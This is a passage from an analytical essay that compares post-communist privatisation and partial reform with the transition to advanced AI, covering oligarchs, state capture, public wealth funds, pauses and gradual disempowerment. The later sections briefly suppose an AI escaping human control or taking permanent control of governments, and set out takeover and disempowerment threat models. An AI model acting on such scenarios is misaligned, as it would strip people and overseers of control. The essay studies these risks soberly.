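The economic argument was that politicians had given managers of state firms subsidies in exchange for creating jobs that won votes. An owner who keeps the profits has more reason to refuse such a bargain. Ownership can also discourage theft if the stake is large enough. Suppose a manager can sell a machine worth 100 to a friend's company and pocket 40. A manager with no shares gains 40. One who owns 51 percent of the firm loses 51 as its value falls, so the theft costs him 11 overall. One who owns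 30 percent still gains 10.

Later events fit this defence. Treisman found that businessmen stripped assets from state companies they merely influenced, such as the airline Aeroflot, and used the money to buy shares elsewhere. In companies they owned, they first squeezed out the other shareholders and then began to invest. The defence therefore gives good reason to expect that concentrated private owners will eventually run their firms well, but it does not justify how they obtained the shares or show that the outsiders they squeezed out had to lose.

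The political part of the defence is harder to test. Yeltsin won a referendum on his reforms in April 1993 and the election in 1996, and Russia did not return to communism. Gaidar believed that Zyuganov might have been unbeatable without loans for shares. Treisman doubts that the businessmen needed this incentive to back Yeltsin, since a communist victory threatened them anyway. Vladimir Gusinsky won nothing in the auctions but still used his television network to support Yeltsin.

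### How much of the oligarchs' wealth came from the auctions

In Russia an oligarch is a businessman with enough resources to influence national politics. Treisman calls the common belief that the loans-for-shares auctions created the oligarchs a large exaggeration. The stakes auctioned amounted to 8 to 10 percent of the stock market's value in 1995. The state gave away more, about $2.5 billion, when it exchanged shares in the gas company Gazprom for vouchers, and at least $1 billion of that went to Gazprom's own managers and workers. Only eight of the 87 Russian billionaires on the *Forbes* list in 2008 had any connection to the auctions.

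The auctions look more important when measured by the winners' wealth than by their number. Guriev and Rachinsky listed the 22 largest private business groups in Russia and estimated that their owners had a total of about $110 billion in the spring of 2004. Auction winners owned five of the groups and held about $55 billion, half the total. One of them, Khodorkovsky, had more than $24 billion. By 2008 he was no longer on the billionaires' list because the state had jailed him and broken up Yukos.

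The five owed much of that fortune to other sources, including rising oil prices and, at LUKoil, shares that insiders had acquired in other ways. The auctions therefore explain the rise of few oligarchs, but they made possible the fortunes of several of the richest. Most of the others were either older men who had managed Soviet firms or worked in the ministries above them, and turned control into ownership, or younger men who made their first money in the late 1980s by buying at official prices and selling at market prices. Hellman's theory of partial reform centres on this second kind of profit. It gave the younger men cash to use when fast privatisation began, so some of the winners from fast privatisation had gained their advantage under gradual reform.

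A few oligarchs built their businesses without political connections or rigged auctions. One of the smallest of the oligarchs' companies was Wimm-Bill-Dann, which made juice and dairy products. Its founders borrowed $50,000 in 1992 to lease a production line in a Moscow dairy, and ten years later they listed the company in New York.

### How the oligarchs ran their companies

Oil output at the firms that oligarchs had won in the auctions rose by 62 percent between 1999 and 2003, compared with 46 percent at the two firms run by red directors and 15 percent at three state-owned companies. Critics had expected the new owners to strip the companies and leave them to fail. Treisman also reports that pretax profits at Yukos grew 36-fold between 1996 and 2001, though the price of oil hardly changed. The output figures are better evidence, because an owner who has been hiding profits through transfer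 pricing can raise the reported figure just by stopping.

Guriev and Rachinsky compared about 1,000 industrial firms in the same industries and regions. In 2002, productivity grew about 8 percentage points faster in the oligarchs' firms, and 11 points faster in foreign-owned firms, than in firms with other private Russian owners. In earlier years they found no significant difference in growth, and the oligarchs' firms had been less productive. Restructuring may have taken years, or the oligarchs may have bought weak firms and improved them. They may also have picked firms with good prospects or benefited from political connections. One year of results is not enough to separate these explanations.

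Economic power remained concentrated even though management improved. In June 2003, ten families or business groups owned 60 percent of the Russian stock market. The top ten owned less than 30 percent in the large countries of continental Europe, and 58 percent in Indonesia under President Suharto, before 1997.

The oligarchs used their influence both for and against reform. Their lobby pressed for lower taxes and better courts, but put less effort into changes that would mainly have helped smaller competitors. Oleg Deripaska, who controlled much of the motor industry, was among those who wanted protection from imports. High tariffs on used foreign cars let Russian carmakers charge an extra $2,000 to $4,000 for cars that cost $4,000 to $8,000. The car lobby also helped delay Russia's entry to the World Trade Organization.

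The individual winners were less secure than their share of the economy suggests. The 1998 financial crisis destroyed two of the seven or eight groups that had dominated business under Yeltsin, and by 2005 Berezovsky and Gusinsky were in exile and Khodorkovsky was in prison. In a 2003 poll, 88 percent of Russians said that all large fortunes were illegally acquired, which probably made it easier for President Vladimir Putin to move against their owners. Fast privatisation made state planning very hard to restore, but it did not create property rights that could restrain the state, and much of the wealth later passed to people close to Putin.

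### Why Poland's large firms escaped a similar scramble

Poland's large firms stayed in state hands for years after the big bang, because employee councils had to agree to changes in their firms and successive governments argued over how to privatise them. The state leased many smaller firms to their employees, who paid for them over several years. Insiders gained from privatisation in Poland too, but they paid more and got less valuable firms.

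When mass privatisation finally began, citizens received certificates that they could exchange for shares in 15 investment funds. Each company had one fund as its lead shareholder, holding 33 percent, and workers received 15 percent. A manager who wanted to sell assets to a friend therefore faced a large owner whose money was at stake. Russian reformers had considered such funds but rejected them, partly because the managers' lobby would have blocked them and partly because the reformers feared politicians would control them.

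Boycko and colleagues cite evidence that many Polish firms began to restructure while the state still owned them, because they faced competition from imports and stricter bank lending. They doubted that this would work in Russia, where the central bank was still giving loss-making firms large amounts of money. Delaying privatization caused problems in Poland too, where politicians kept the power to appoint managers and coal mines went on losing money for decades.

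The two countries also entered the period with different legal traditions, so the pace of sales was only one of several influences. But that pace may also have affected the law. Woodruff (2003), in *Property Rights in Context*, explains how each country's company law later worked partly by the way the country privatised.

The Polish case suggests a distinction between fast changes in rules and fast transfers of assets. A government that frees the price of bread can correct a mistake the next month, but giving away an oil company is harder to reverse because the new owner can use the oil money to oppose any correction.

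### What insiders could take in an AI transition

In an AI transition, the assets worth seizing early include compute (the chips and data centres that train and run models), model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), shares in the leading companies, and access to government. Weights are stored in a file, so unlike an oil field they can be copied, though a thief would need a great deal of compute to use them widely. Shares carry a claim on future profits and sometimes votes. Access to government can bring contracts, exemptions and advance notice of rules.

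The possible insiders include founders, senior researchers, early investors, cloud companies, chipmakers and the officials who regulate or buy from them. Which of them would gain most depends on what is scarce. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model how AI that helps with AI research could speed up its own development. Their basic condition for an acceleration that needs no extra staff or chips is

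a + b × c > 1

Here a is how much faster researchers find improvements when existing algorithms are 1 percent more efficient, leaving aside any help from AI; b is how much faster they find improvements when AI is 1 percent more capable; and c is how much more capable AI becomes when its algorithms are 1 percent more efficient. If a is 0.3, b is 0.5 and c is 1.2, then a + bc is 0.9 and progress gradually slows. If b rises to 0.8, a + bc is 1.26 and progress accelerates.

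Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI progress would begin to accelerate itself if a one-point rise on a standard index of AI capability made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual figure has been 9 percent since coding agents appeared, and that it is rising. AI can therefore speed up research, as METR found at Anthropic, without yet reaching that threshold. They add that the acceleration might not last, because researchers may run short of compute, data or human judgement.

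Each of those shortages would favour different people. If experiments have to wait for chips, the owners of data centres can demand a large share of the gains. If human judgement is the limit, senior researchers can ask for more, or leave and start a rival. If AI removes the need for both, power passes to whoever controls the best model.

A lead of only a year or two can have lasting effects if the leader uses it to buy assets that outlive the lead. In 1995, Potanin's and Khodorkovsky's banks had money when few others in Russia did. Both banks failed after the 1998 crisis, but by then Potanin controlled Norilsk Nickel and Khodorkovsky controlled Yukos. An AI company with a brief lead could similarly sign long contracts for chips and electricity, buy other businesses or persuade a government to depend on it. A fast takeoff would give rivals and regulators less time to respond before it did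 these things.

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes how such an advantage might grow into political power. In his scenario, governments that want growth and fear foreign rivals give AI companies special legal treatment. The companies use it to take over large parts of other industries, such as energy and logistics, and become partners of the security services. They can then harm a country or a disfavoured firm by cutting off its access to AI. Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, calls this a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but extreme outcome, and says it depends on how hard it is for competitors to catch up with the leading models. If they can catch up cheaply, customers can switch to them and the threat is much weaker.

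Carvalho also describes a mechanism that does not depend on a lead. Elites have historically needed other people as workers, soldiers and taxpayers. If AI and robots can fill those roles, elites have less reason to pay for public schools or support a universal income. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine made a related argument in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), comparing income from AI with income from oil. A government that relies on oil income has less need for a productive population, so it has less reason to invest in one.

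Russian privatisation gives some support to the idea that people receive a share when others need their consent. Workers got generous terms because reformers needed the workers' lobby to defeat the managers. If workers have similar bargaining power over AI, they may have to use it before AI can do their jobs. But the Russian workers' shares soon gave them little protection, so the form of a concession matters as much as its size.

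### Vouchers for AI

Several proposals would spread ownership of AI more widely. In April 2026 OpenAI suggested a public wealth fund that would give citizens a stake in growth from AI. Bostrom has proposed an "open global investment" model, in which companies develop advanced AI under government rules and people anywhere can buy their shares. The research organisation Epoch AI has ranked a range of schemes by how much control over capital they give people. Cash payments give recipients no control, but voting shares can give them some.

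Giving citizens more control does not always protect them better. Russians could exchange their vouchers for voting shares in individual companies, but insiders could still make those shares nearly worthless. A citizen with a few shares in an AI company would also find it hard to notice if the company rented computing power from its founder's other business at twice the market price. This transfer pricing would move profit to a business in which the public owns no shares. People who need money might sell their shares at once, as many Russians sold their vouchers. A ban on selling would prevent that but would not stop the company from issuing more shares.

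A wealth fund with many holdings is safer from self-dealing in any one company. If it divides its money equally among 20 companies and insiders take half the value of one, the fund loses 2.5 percent. Diversification helps much less if AI concentrates most of the economy's profits in two or three firms, or if those firms move their best assets into private companies that the fund doesn't own. The experience of the Russian voucher funds suggests that a fund would also need enough votes and legal power to stop such transfers.

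Another weakness of a public fund is that politicians can change what it pays. Alaska has put part of its oil income into a permanent fund since the 1970s and pays residents a yearly dividend from it. In 2016, when the state was short of money, the governor cut the dividend roughly in half, to $1,022. The fund survived, but residents owned no shares in it that would have entitled them to the rest.

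Bostrom's model relies on existing company law and property rights, so it could start sooner than a new international institution. It favours people who have money to invest, unlike a voucher, which gives everyone the same amount. It also leaves foreign shareholders dependent on the government of the company's home country. After Russia dismantled Yukos, an arbitration tribunal in The Hague awarded the company's former majority shareholders about $50 billion in 2014, and Russia refused to pay. A government that regarded advanced AI as vital to its security might treat foreign shareholders the same way.

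Voting rights can be separate from share ownership, which can protect an owner whose percentage is shrinking. After OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation held about 26 percent of the company's shares but kept the right to appoint the board. New investment can reduce the foundation's percentage without affecting that right. The right is only useful if the foundation is independent of the executives it oversees and a court or public official will enforce it.

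A public fund could also have a right to buy new shares on the same terms as everyone else. In the earlier example of dilution, the outsiders held 40 of 100 shares when insiders issued themselves 100 more at 0.10 each. With such a right, the outsiders could have bought 40 of the new shares for 4. Their 80 shares would then have been worth 44, so they would have lost nothing. If the company had instead sold the new shares at their full value of 1 each, the outsiders could have bought none and still held shares worth 40, but their part of the votes would have fallen from 40 to 20 percent. Staying at 40 percent would have cost them 40. AI companies raise very large sums by selling new shares, so a fund that starts with a large stake and no further income could keep its wealth and still lose its influence.

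## Entrenchment when change is gradual

Insiders can profit from slow reform as well as from fast privatisation. A trader with permission to buy oil at a low official price and sell it abroad at the world price makes money only while the two prices differ, so he has reason to stop the reform halfway. If insiders like him usually succeed, a country that reforms in stages may spend decades in a condition that its government expected to last a few years. That would support premise 1 of the argument for speed, that danger accumulates with the time a society spends in the intermediate condition.

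### Why winners might block reform

*Winners Take All* (Hellman 1998) argued that the main resistance to economic reform came from people who were already doing well out of it. In the early 1990s, most political scientists had expected the losers to block reform. They described living standards during reform as a J-curve, which falls before it rises, and thought the public would vote the reformers out during the fall. Many therefore advised shielding reformers from voters by giving more power to presidents or technocrats.

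Some managers of state firms bought subsidised oil and gas and sold it abroad at world prices. Others took cheap state loans meant to keep their factories running and lent the money out at high interest. Local officials kept competitors out of their regions to protect monopolies that paid them a share. These people wanted to keep the remaining controls that gave them an advantage, but they did not want central planning back, because they made their profits in the new markets. Hellman calls the result a "partial reform equilibrium".

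Suppose ten traders in a country of 1,000 people each make 30 a year from price gaps that cost each of the other 990 people 0.5 a year. Finishing the reform would end both the profits and the losses, and would give everyone 1 a year from a more productive economy. Each trader would be 29 worse off and everyone else 1.5 better off. The country would gain 1,195 a year, but ten people with 29 each at stake can organise more easily than 990 people with 1.5 each at stake.

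If political competition forces the traders to share their 300 among 500 people, each gets only 0.6, so they would all do better by finishing the reform. This is why Hellman wanted governments to give the losers more political influence, the opposite of the usual advice.

A fast start should also weaken the winners, because their profits are smaller and end sooner. Even a big bang leaves some gaps to exploit, since breaking up a monopoly takes longer than freeing a price. If each year of partial reform carries a 10 percent chance that the winners become strong enough to block the remaining reforms, a country that needs two years has a 19 percent chance of getting stuck, and one that needs five years has a 41 percent chance.

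### Evidence from the first five years

Hellman used the World Bank's liberalisation scores to sort the post-communist countries into four groups, leaving out those at war.

| Extent of reform | Average rise in Gini coefficient, 1987–88 to 1993–94 | Average fall in output, 1989 to 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced | 18% | 19% |
| High intermediate | 43% | 35% |
| Low intermediate | 53% | 43% |
| Slow | 30% | 28% |

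The countries in the middle did worst on both measures, as the theory predicts. In Russia, a low intermediate reformer, inequality doubled. The richest fifth's share of income rose by 20 percentage points, compared with an average of 2.8 points among the advanced reformers.

Voters punished reformers, but the reforms survived. Reform governments lost office in six of the 11 countries in the top two groups. Between 1989 and 1994, liberalisation scores fell only in Bulgaria and Slovakia, and then only from 0.9 to 0.8 on a scale that ends at 1. Governments in the top two groups lasted about 25 months on average, and Poland had seven prime ministers between 1990 and 1997. In most of the slower countries, the same president stayed in power throughout.

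Hellman also found that countries with more political rights had reformed further, with a correlation of 0.78, where 1 would be a perfect match. He acknowledges that such correlations cannot prove causation. All five advanced reformers were in Central Europe, so the comparison has the same regional problem as the studies of output.

His measure of how uneven each country's reforms were, the variance of its nine EBRD scores, has another weakness. He found the highest variance in the two middle groups, but the scale produces some of this pattern automatically. A country with a middling average can score very high on some reforms and very low on others, while one with an average near the top or bottom of the scale must have similar scores on nearly all of them.

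The groups also reflect how far a country had reformed, not how fast. Hungary was an advanced reformer even though its government openly chose gradualism. Estonia moved very fast but was in the high intermediate group, probably because it had started later. Hellman's evidence is therefore about the harm of partial reform, and it counts against gradualism only if moving slowly makes a country more likely to stop partway.

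### Measuring state capture

State capture occurs when private firms pay officials to shape laws, decrees or court rulings in their favour. In ordinary bribery, a firm pays to get around an existing rule, for example by bribing a tax inspector to overlook a debt. If the firm instead pays members of parliament to abolish the tax, it has captured part of the state.

In the summer of 1999, interviewers for the EBRD and the World Bank questioned owners and senior managers at nearly 4,000 firms in 22 countries. Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann (2001) used the answers to build an index of state capture in *Capture al Estado, capture al día*, the Spanish version of a World Bank paper from 2000. Respondents said whether each of six practices had significantly affected their business: the sale of parliamentary votes, presidential decrees, criminal rulings and commercial rulings, the misuse of central bank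 money, and illegal payments to political parties. The index is the percentage of firms that reported a significant effect, averaged across the six practices.

| Country | Capture index | Ordinary bribes, % of firms' revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Azerbaijan | 41 | 5.7 |
| Russia | 32 | 2.8 |
| Ukraine | 32 | 4.4 |
| Latvia | 30 | 1.4 |
| Kyrgyzstan | 29 | 5.3 |
| Poland | 12 | 1.6 |
| Estonia | 10 | 1.6 |
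| Belarus | 8 | 1.3 |
| Hungary | 7 | 1.7 |
| Slovenia | 7 | 1.4 |
| Uzbekistan | 6 | 4.4 |

The average for all 22 countries was 20. Most of the high-capture countries had freed prices and privatised firms but had done much less to build courts and regulators. This fits Hellman's theory, but the speed of reform does not explain the scores well. Hungary and Slovenia reformed gradually and had little capture, while Latvia and Kyrgyzstan reformed fast and had a lot.

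Firms that practised state capture benefited from it. According to *State Capture in Transition*, Hellman and Kaufmann's statement to South Africa's official inquiry into state capture, these firms grew more than twice as fast as other firms in high-capture countries and were more than five times as likely to say that their property had become more secure. But businesses as a whole grew less than half as fast in high-capture countries as in low-capture ones.

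The firms that bought laws were often newcomers rather than early winners. Large state firms inherited from communism could usually influence the rules without paying, while new private firms with insecure property rights were more likely to pay. In high-capture countries, 73 percent of the paying firms complained of barriers to competition, compared with 51 percent of ordinary firms. Hellman and colleagues suggest that newcomers bought influence to compete with well-connected older firms. But their sample included few of the largest business groups, so it may miss much of the capture by oligarchs.

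### Whether partial reform causes capture

Capture may cause slow reform rather than result from it. The EBRD's scores cover legal reform and competition policy, the areas that firms with bought influence would most want to block. A country whose government was captured early would therefore score badly later, however fast it had started. Hellman and Kaufmann, in *Confronting the Challenge of State Capture in Transition Economies*, describe a "vicious circle" in which firms and officials who profit from weak government prevent the reforms that would strengthen it. One survey, taken ten years after the fall of the Berlin Wall, cannot show whether capture or slow reform came first.

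Later events suggest that countries can break this entrenchment. Five of the 11 high-capture countries of 1999 have since joined the European Union: Latvia and Slovakia in 2004, Bulgaria and Romania in 2007, and Croatia in 2013. To join, they had to adopt EU competition law and reform their courts. Corruption remained a serious problem, especially in Bulgaria and Romania, but the early winners did not keep these economies half reformed. The prospect of membership gave governments and voters an unusually strong reason to continue reforming.

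Both sides claim Russia as evidence. Åslund argues that Russia's reform was too partial because some controls survived the big bang. In the spring of 1992, the official Russian price of oil was about 1 percent of the world price, and he estimates that profits from exporting goods bought at controlled prices came to roughly 30 percent of that year's output. Critics of shock therapy blame the rapid privatisation that followed. The two accounts are compatible, since some insiders earned money from price gaps and then used it to buy shares. Russia is poor evidence about speed in general because it changed prices and ownership quickly but left some of the most profitable controls in place.

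### Ukraine, Belarus and Uzbekistan

In Ukraine, a price gap lasted a long time. After independence in 1991, the government kept many controls and had the central bank finance loss-making farms and factories. Consumer prices rose by more than 10,000 percent in 1993. Leonid Kuchma, elected president in 1994, freed most prices, but households still paid far less for gas than industry did. Traders with political connections could get gas meant for households and sell it to factories.

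Successive governments kept that gap open for about twenty years. By 2014 the state gas company's losses were costing the country more than 5 percent of its output. The government closed most of the gap in 2015 and 2016, when it was fighting a war, short of money and under pressure from the IMF. Voters also liked cheap gas, so the traders were not alone in defending it. Hellman's distinction between winners and losers is less clear when households want to keep the same price control as the people exploiting it.

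Waiting to privatise did not protect Ukraine's state property either. In 2004 the government sold Kryvorizhstal, the country's largest steel mill, for about $800 million to a group that included Kuchma's son-in-law. Mass protests that winter overturned a rigged presidential election. Courts cancelled the sale, and the new government auctioned the mill again in 2005 for $4.8 billion. Insiders could still get state assets cheaply 13 years after independence, but an election and a court could take them back. Transparency International's *The state of corruption*, a 2015 study of Ukraine and four other former Soviet republics, found that powerful interests still controlled important institutions, which prevented anti-corruption laws from being enforced.

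In Belarus the main winner was the president. Alexander Lukashenko won the 1994 election by promising to fight corruption, then stopped most privatisation and gained sweeping powers in a 1996 referendum. Belarusian refineries bought Russian crude oil at a discount and sold fuel to Europe at market prices. Much of the profit went to the state and helped Lukashenko pay for jobs and wages without giving up control.

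Firms in Belarus reported little capture, but the survey measured only private purchases of laws and rulings. Hellman and colleagues warn that the concept may mean little in countries with such a small private sector and such a strong ruler. Transparency International left Belarus out of its study because independent research on corruption there was too difficult. When Lukashenko claimed 80 percent of the vote in 2020, hundreds of thousands of people protested. Police detained more than 30,000, and Lukashenko stayed in power.

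Uzbekistan avoided a deep slump, but its politics changed little for 25 years. From 1996 President Islam Karimov's government restricted access to foreign currency. By 2017 a dollar cost about 4,200 soms at the official rate and nearly twice that on the black market, so anyone allowed to buy dollars officially could almost double their money by reselling them. According to American prosecutors, foreign telephone companies also paid Karimov's daughter more than $800 million in bribes for access to the Uzbek market. The government ended the double exchange rate in September 2017, a year after Karimov died.

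Profitable controls lasted for decades in these countries, which gives premise 1 considerable support. But Hungary and Slovenia also reformed gradually, and opponents there could challenge the government in elections and courts. The danger added by a year of partial reform seems to have depended heavily on whether people could remove those who profited from it.

### China's long intermediate period

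Hellman's study did not cover China, which is the hardest case for his theory. Dual-track pricing lasted for about a decade there. Officials and their relatives obtained steel, fuel or import permits at official prices and resold them at a profit, a practice called *guandao*, or official profiteering. The economist Hu Heli estimated that in 1988 the gaps between official and market prices, interest rates and exchange rates were worth about 30 percent of national income.

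Although China's economy was growing, anger over profiteering and the inflation of 1988 helped bring huge crowds into Tiananmen Square in the spring of 1989. That June the army killed hundreds of people, and perhaps many more, as it crushed the protests. Comparing output alone leaves out this part of the harm that occurred on China's path. It is hard to say whether gradualism or the leaders' sudden attempt to abandon it in 1988 caused the crisis.

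The profiteers did not keep the price gap open. When the government cut credit after 1988, market prices fell towards official ones, which made the two easier to merge. By 1993 the government had freed most industrial prices, and in January 1994 it unified the exchange rate. In the late 1990s it sold or closed many small state firms, and state firms laid off more than 25 million workers. China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. The economy never slumped during this process.

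One possible reason is that the party leadership was strong enough to override the people who profited from the price gap. Those people also had new ways to get rich, through land, construction and private business. The traders in the earlier example would accept further reform if it offered them more than the 30 they made from the gap.

In *How China Escaped Shock Therapy* (2021), the economist Isabella Weber argues that China avoided a Russian-style collapse because its leaders rejected a big bang. They came close to one in 1986 and 1988. In her account, the state kept control of essential goods while markets grew around them, which protected production and the government's ability to steer it. The panic of 1988 supports her warning about freeing prices suddenly, but Vietnam's experience a year later counts against any claim that gradual release was the only safe way.

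The political scientist Minxin Pei argued in *China's Trapped Transition* (2006) that a party that controls the pace of reform will keep the most profitable parts of the economy for itself and its supporters. In *China's Crony Capitalism* (2016), he examined 260 corruption cases in which officials and businesspeople had worked together. He traced much of the corruption to incomplete property reform, which let officials decide who used state land, mines and firms that had no clear owner.

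In his 2006 book, Pei expected the trap to lead to economic stagnation, but China's output more than doubled over the next ten years. His political argument has held up better. The party has kept its monopoly on power, and in 2018 China removed the limit on presidential terms. Weber's book explains how gradual reform can avoid an economic collapse, while Pei's explains why rulers may never finish it. But the party already had its monopoly before reform began, so China's lack of political change is weak evidence that gradual reform caused the entrenchment.

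### Who could profit from a slow AI transition

Oil traders profited because they could buy oil at a low price that others could not get, and because their friends in government kept that price below the one at which the traders sold. A slow AI transition could put some companies in a similar position.

If a government requires a licence to train powerful models, each licence is worth more when fewer companies hold one. Costly requirements can also protect licence holders from smaller rivals. Suppose compliance costs $50 million a year. That is 0.5 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, but half the revenue of a rival that takes in $100 million. The larger company might support the rules because it believes they are necessary and still gain from the rival's difficulties.

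Exclusive use of unreleased models could bring larger gains. A pause in releases, like Anthropic's, lets an AI company's own capabilities move further ahead of those available to everyone else, while a pause in training does not. Slowing deployment while capabilities keep growing is therefore the closest AI equivalent to partial reform. The comparison is imperfect because an AI company gives up sales while it holds a model back, whereas oil traders lost nothing while the controls lasted.

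Regulators may also come to depend on a few companies for information, testing tools and expert staff, which can give those companies influence without bribes. Hellman and Kaufmann report that a 2004 survey of business executives in 104 countries found that, in rich countries, ordinary bribery was rare but state capture was much more common. They count legal methods such as lobbying and campaign finance as possible forms of capture. Similarly, an AI company may break no law by helping to write a safety test that its own model will pass easily.

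In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor warn about restrictions that concentrate power. They expect AI to spread slowly through the economy, as earlier technologies did, and worry more about people using it to exploit others than about AI escaping human control. They oppose "nonproliferation", which includes licences to build models, export controls and bans on releasing model weights.

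Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such limits reduce competition and leave many products dependent on the same few models, so one flaw can expose them all. Computer worms exploited a similar dependence on Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Limits also leave safety research to the companies' own staff, because outsiders lack the access they need. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society better able to withstand accidents and attacks, through incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, stronger technical defences and more competition.

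They acknowledge that open models and more competition could make a superintelligence harder to control. They cautiously recommend these measures for now, and want governments to be ready to change course. They are confident partly because they believe companies will test a system in minor jobs before trusting it with important ones. The 2026 incident with OpenAI's agents weakens that belief, but not their argument about concentration. A government may have to accept some concentration to keep a dangerous model from people who would misuse it, and it would then need a way to stop the licence holders from blocking later changes to the rules.

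### How a pause could do harm

Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause in AI development, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Several would entrench someone's power. An exemption for national security could move the work into military programmes with less public oversight. Enforcing a pause could require a powerful control apparatus that governments later use for other purposes. Development could also continue in secret or in countries that refuse to cooperate, giving the advantage to the least scrupulous developers.

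A short pause might also become permanent. Bostrom suggests that the people with most influence over whether to end it may usually be fairly young and healthy, and so willing to wait a few decades for the benefits of superintelligence. Decades later, a new group in the same position may decide to wait again. The delay could therefore continue indefinitely even if nobody profits from it, whereas in Hellman's theory reform stops because somebody profits from stopping it.

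Other harms would appear when the pause ended. If governments banned the training of large models for three years while chips and algorithms each became twice as good every year, the same budget would buy 64 times as much effective computing power at the end of the ban. Developers could then make three years' worth of progress in one jump, and nobody would have had the chance to adapt to the models in between. A ban that also covered research on chips and algorithms would reduce this risk but require much more control.

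The harms depend on who pauses. If the leading company pauses voluntarily, the pause ends when a competitor catches up, so it creates little lasting power. But a two-month lead allows only about two months of safety work. A government moratorium can last longer but brings greater risks of bureaucracy and military control. Bostrom thinks a tightly enforced international ban has the greatest risk of becoming permanent, because development could not continue anywhere. The kinds of pause that allow the most safety work are therefore also the most likely to entrench somebody in power.

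Bostrom considers many of these harms plausible but does not estimate how likely they are. He also notes that calling for a pause could bring benefits even if no pause happens, such as more money for safety research. His list gives governments reasons to design a pause carefully, but it does not show that a pause would do more harm than continuing at full speed.

### Gradual loss of human influence

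Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a danger that requires neither a sudden leap in AI nor a plan to seize power. Like Carvalho, they argue that institutions serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. They extend this argument to culture, since ideas need people to spread them. If AI can do people's work at lower cost, competition will push firms and governments to replace them, even if nobody wants humanity to lose control.

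People could try to use one institution to protect themselves from another, but this may only move the problem. If a government taxed AI companies and paid every citizen an income, citizens would depend on the government for money, and the government would no longer need taxes from their work. Kulveit and colleagues also expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. Life might seem to improve for years, with less crime, better services and a growing economy, while elections had less and less effect on important decisions.

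This argument is a reason to protect human influence at any speed, and gives little support to hurrying. It does appear to support premise 1 strongly, because a slow transition could be dangerous without any accident, but the danger grows with the number of human roles that AI takes over, and a fast transition would reach the same point sooner. Finishing the reform in Hellman's theory removes the profits that made the intermediate condition harmful, whereas finishing the transition in gradual disempowerment makes people's loss of influence complete, unless they have first found another way to keep control. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that when AI speeds up cultural change, people have less time to build resistance to harmful ideas.

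In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios leave out political conflict. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe many processes that reinforce the danger but none that would slow it. He expects people to organise for and against AI before it reaches its full power. The expectation of powerful AI could cause social upheaval before anyone builds it, just as a rumour can cause a run on a sound bank.

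Jedlička's criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people would not notice the danger and stop it. They answer that pressure from companies, rival states and popular culture would weaken each attempt. But he is right that they give resistance a small role, and resistance succeeded several times in post-communist countries. Ukrainians recovered a steel mill through protests, an election and a court ruling. Hellman and Kaufmann also found much less state capture in countries with stronger civil liberties, even among countries at the same stage of reform.

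A slower AI transition would give opponents more time to win elections, bring lawsuits and organise strikes. But Belarus shows that extra time helps little once a ruler controls the courts, the police and the vote count. Strikes would also be much less effective once employers could replace strikers with AI. Governments that slow AI down would therefore need to limit the early winners' advantages near the start, for example by making licences expire and giving independent researchers access to unreleased models.

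## Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

The post-communist record is most useful for judging the middle of a transition, when a society has dropped some of its old rules but not finished writing new ones. It is a weaker guide to premise 3, that the state that follows is safer and lasts, and to premise 4, that somebody can choose the speed of the transition and complete it. On both points, reformers after 1989 had advantages that nobody building AI has.

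### A destination that people could visit

Polish reformers had nearby examples of the kind of economy they wanted to build. Austria and West Germany had run market economies for decades, with central banks, bankruptcy courts and commercial codes that Poland could copy. When Poland introduced value added tax in 1993, West Germany had collected it since 1968. Economists argued about how to make the transition and how fast, but they had plenty of evidence that people could live safely in a market economy.

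Reformers did worse where they had no example to copy. No market economy had ever given away most of its industry through vouchers, and Russia's attempt to do so led to much of the self-dealing that followed.

No society has lived with superintelligence, so premise 3 depends entirely on argument. This difference favours moving slowly, because the chance to stop is more valuable when people don't know where a transition will lead. But they also know less about how to use the extra time. A Polish gradualist in 1990 could name the institutions the country needed before it sold its factories, while nobody can list the institutions needed for superintelligence with the same confidence.

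### Losses that nobody could make good

Poland's output was back above its 1989 level by 1996. Some AI failures would allow no such recovery, because a system that killed most people or took permanent control of governments would leave nobody able to correct the mistake. None of the post-communist transitions ended in that kind of disaster, but this is weak evidence that even similar transitions are safe. If each of 30 countries had run a 3 percent risk of such a disaster, there would still have been a 40 percent chance that none occurred.

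The Soviet collapse did involve one danger on that scale, because it left thousands of nuclear weapons in Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. By the end of 1996 all three had sent their warheads to Russia, partly in return for American money and promises about their security. Governments handled this separately from economic reform, by counting and moving particular weapons, and the speed of price reform had little to do with the result.

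Irreversible losses are a reason to slow down if haste causes them, but waiting can cause them too. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note from a research group on the transition to advanced AI, suggests that the years before superintelligence may be unusually dangerous. Somebody might use early AI to engineer a pandemic before better AI can prevent one, and a war between great powers may be most likely just before one of them pulls ahead. Irreversibility therefore makes both state risk and step risk more serious, and does not by itself favour a fast or a gradual transition. Many other harms from AI, such as lost jobs and faulty products, are closer to Poland's slump than to extinction, so the reform record applies to them more directly.

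### Nobody sets the timetable

Balcerowicz could choose to start Poland's reforms on 1 January 1990 because the government controlled them, and Hungary lost nothing by waiting. But AI companies and the states behind them set their pace in response to one another. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) quotes President Trump as saying in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins."

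A single company can speed up a race much more easily than it can slow it down. Suppose five companies would reach some dangerous capability in 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 months. If the leader stops, the capability arrives one month later. If the slowest company instead doubles its speed, the capability arrives three months earlier.

The example assumes that the followers don't depend on the leader. But in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2026, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argues that Chinese developers largely build on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow China too. If he is right, the United States has more control over the pace than the example suggests.

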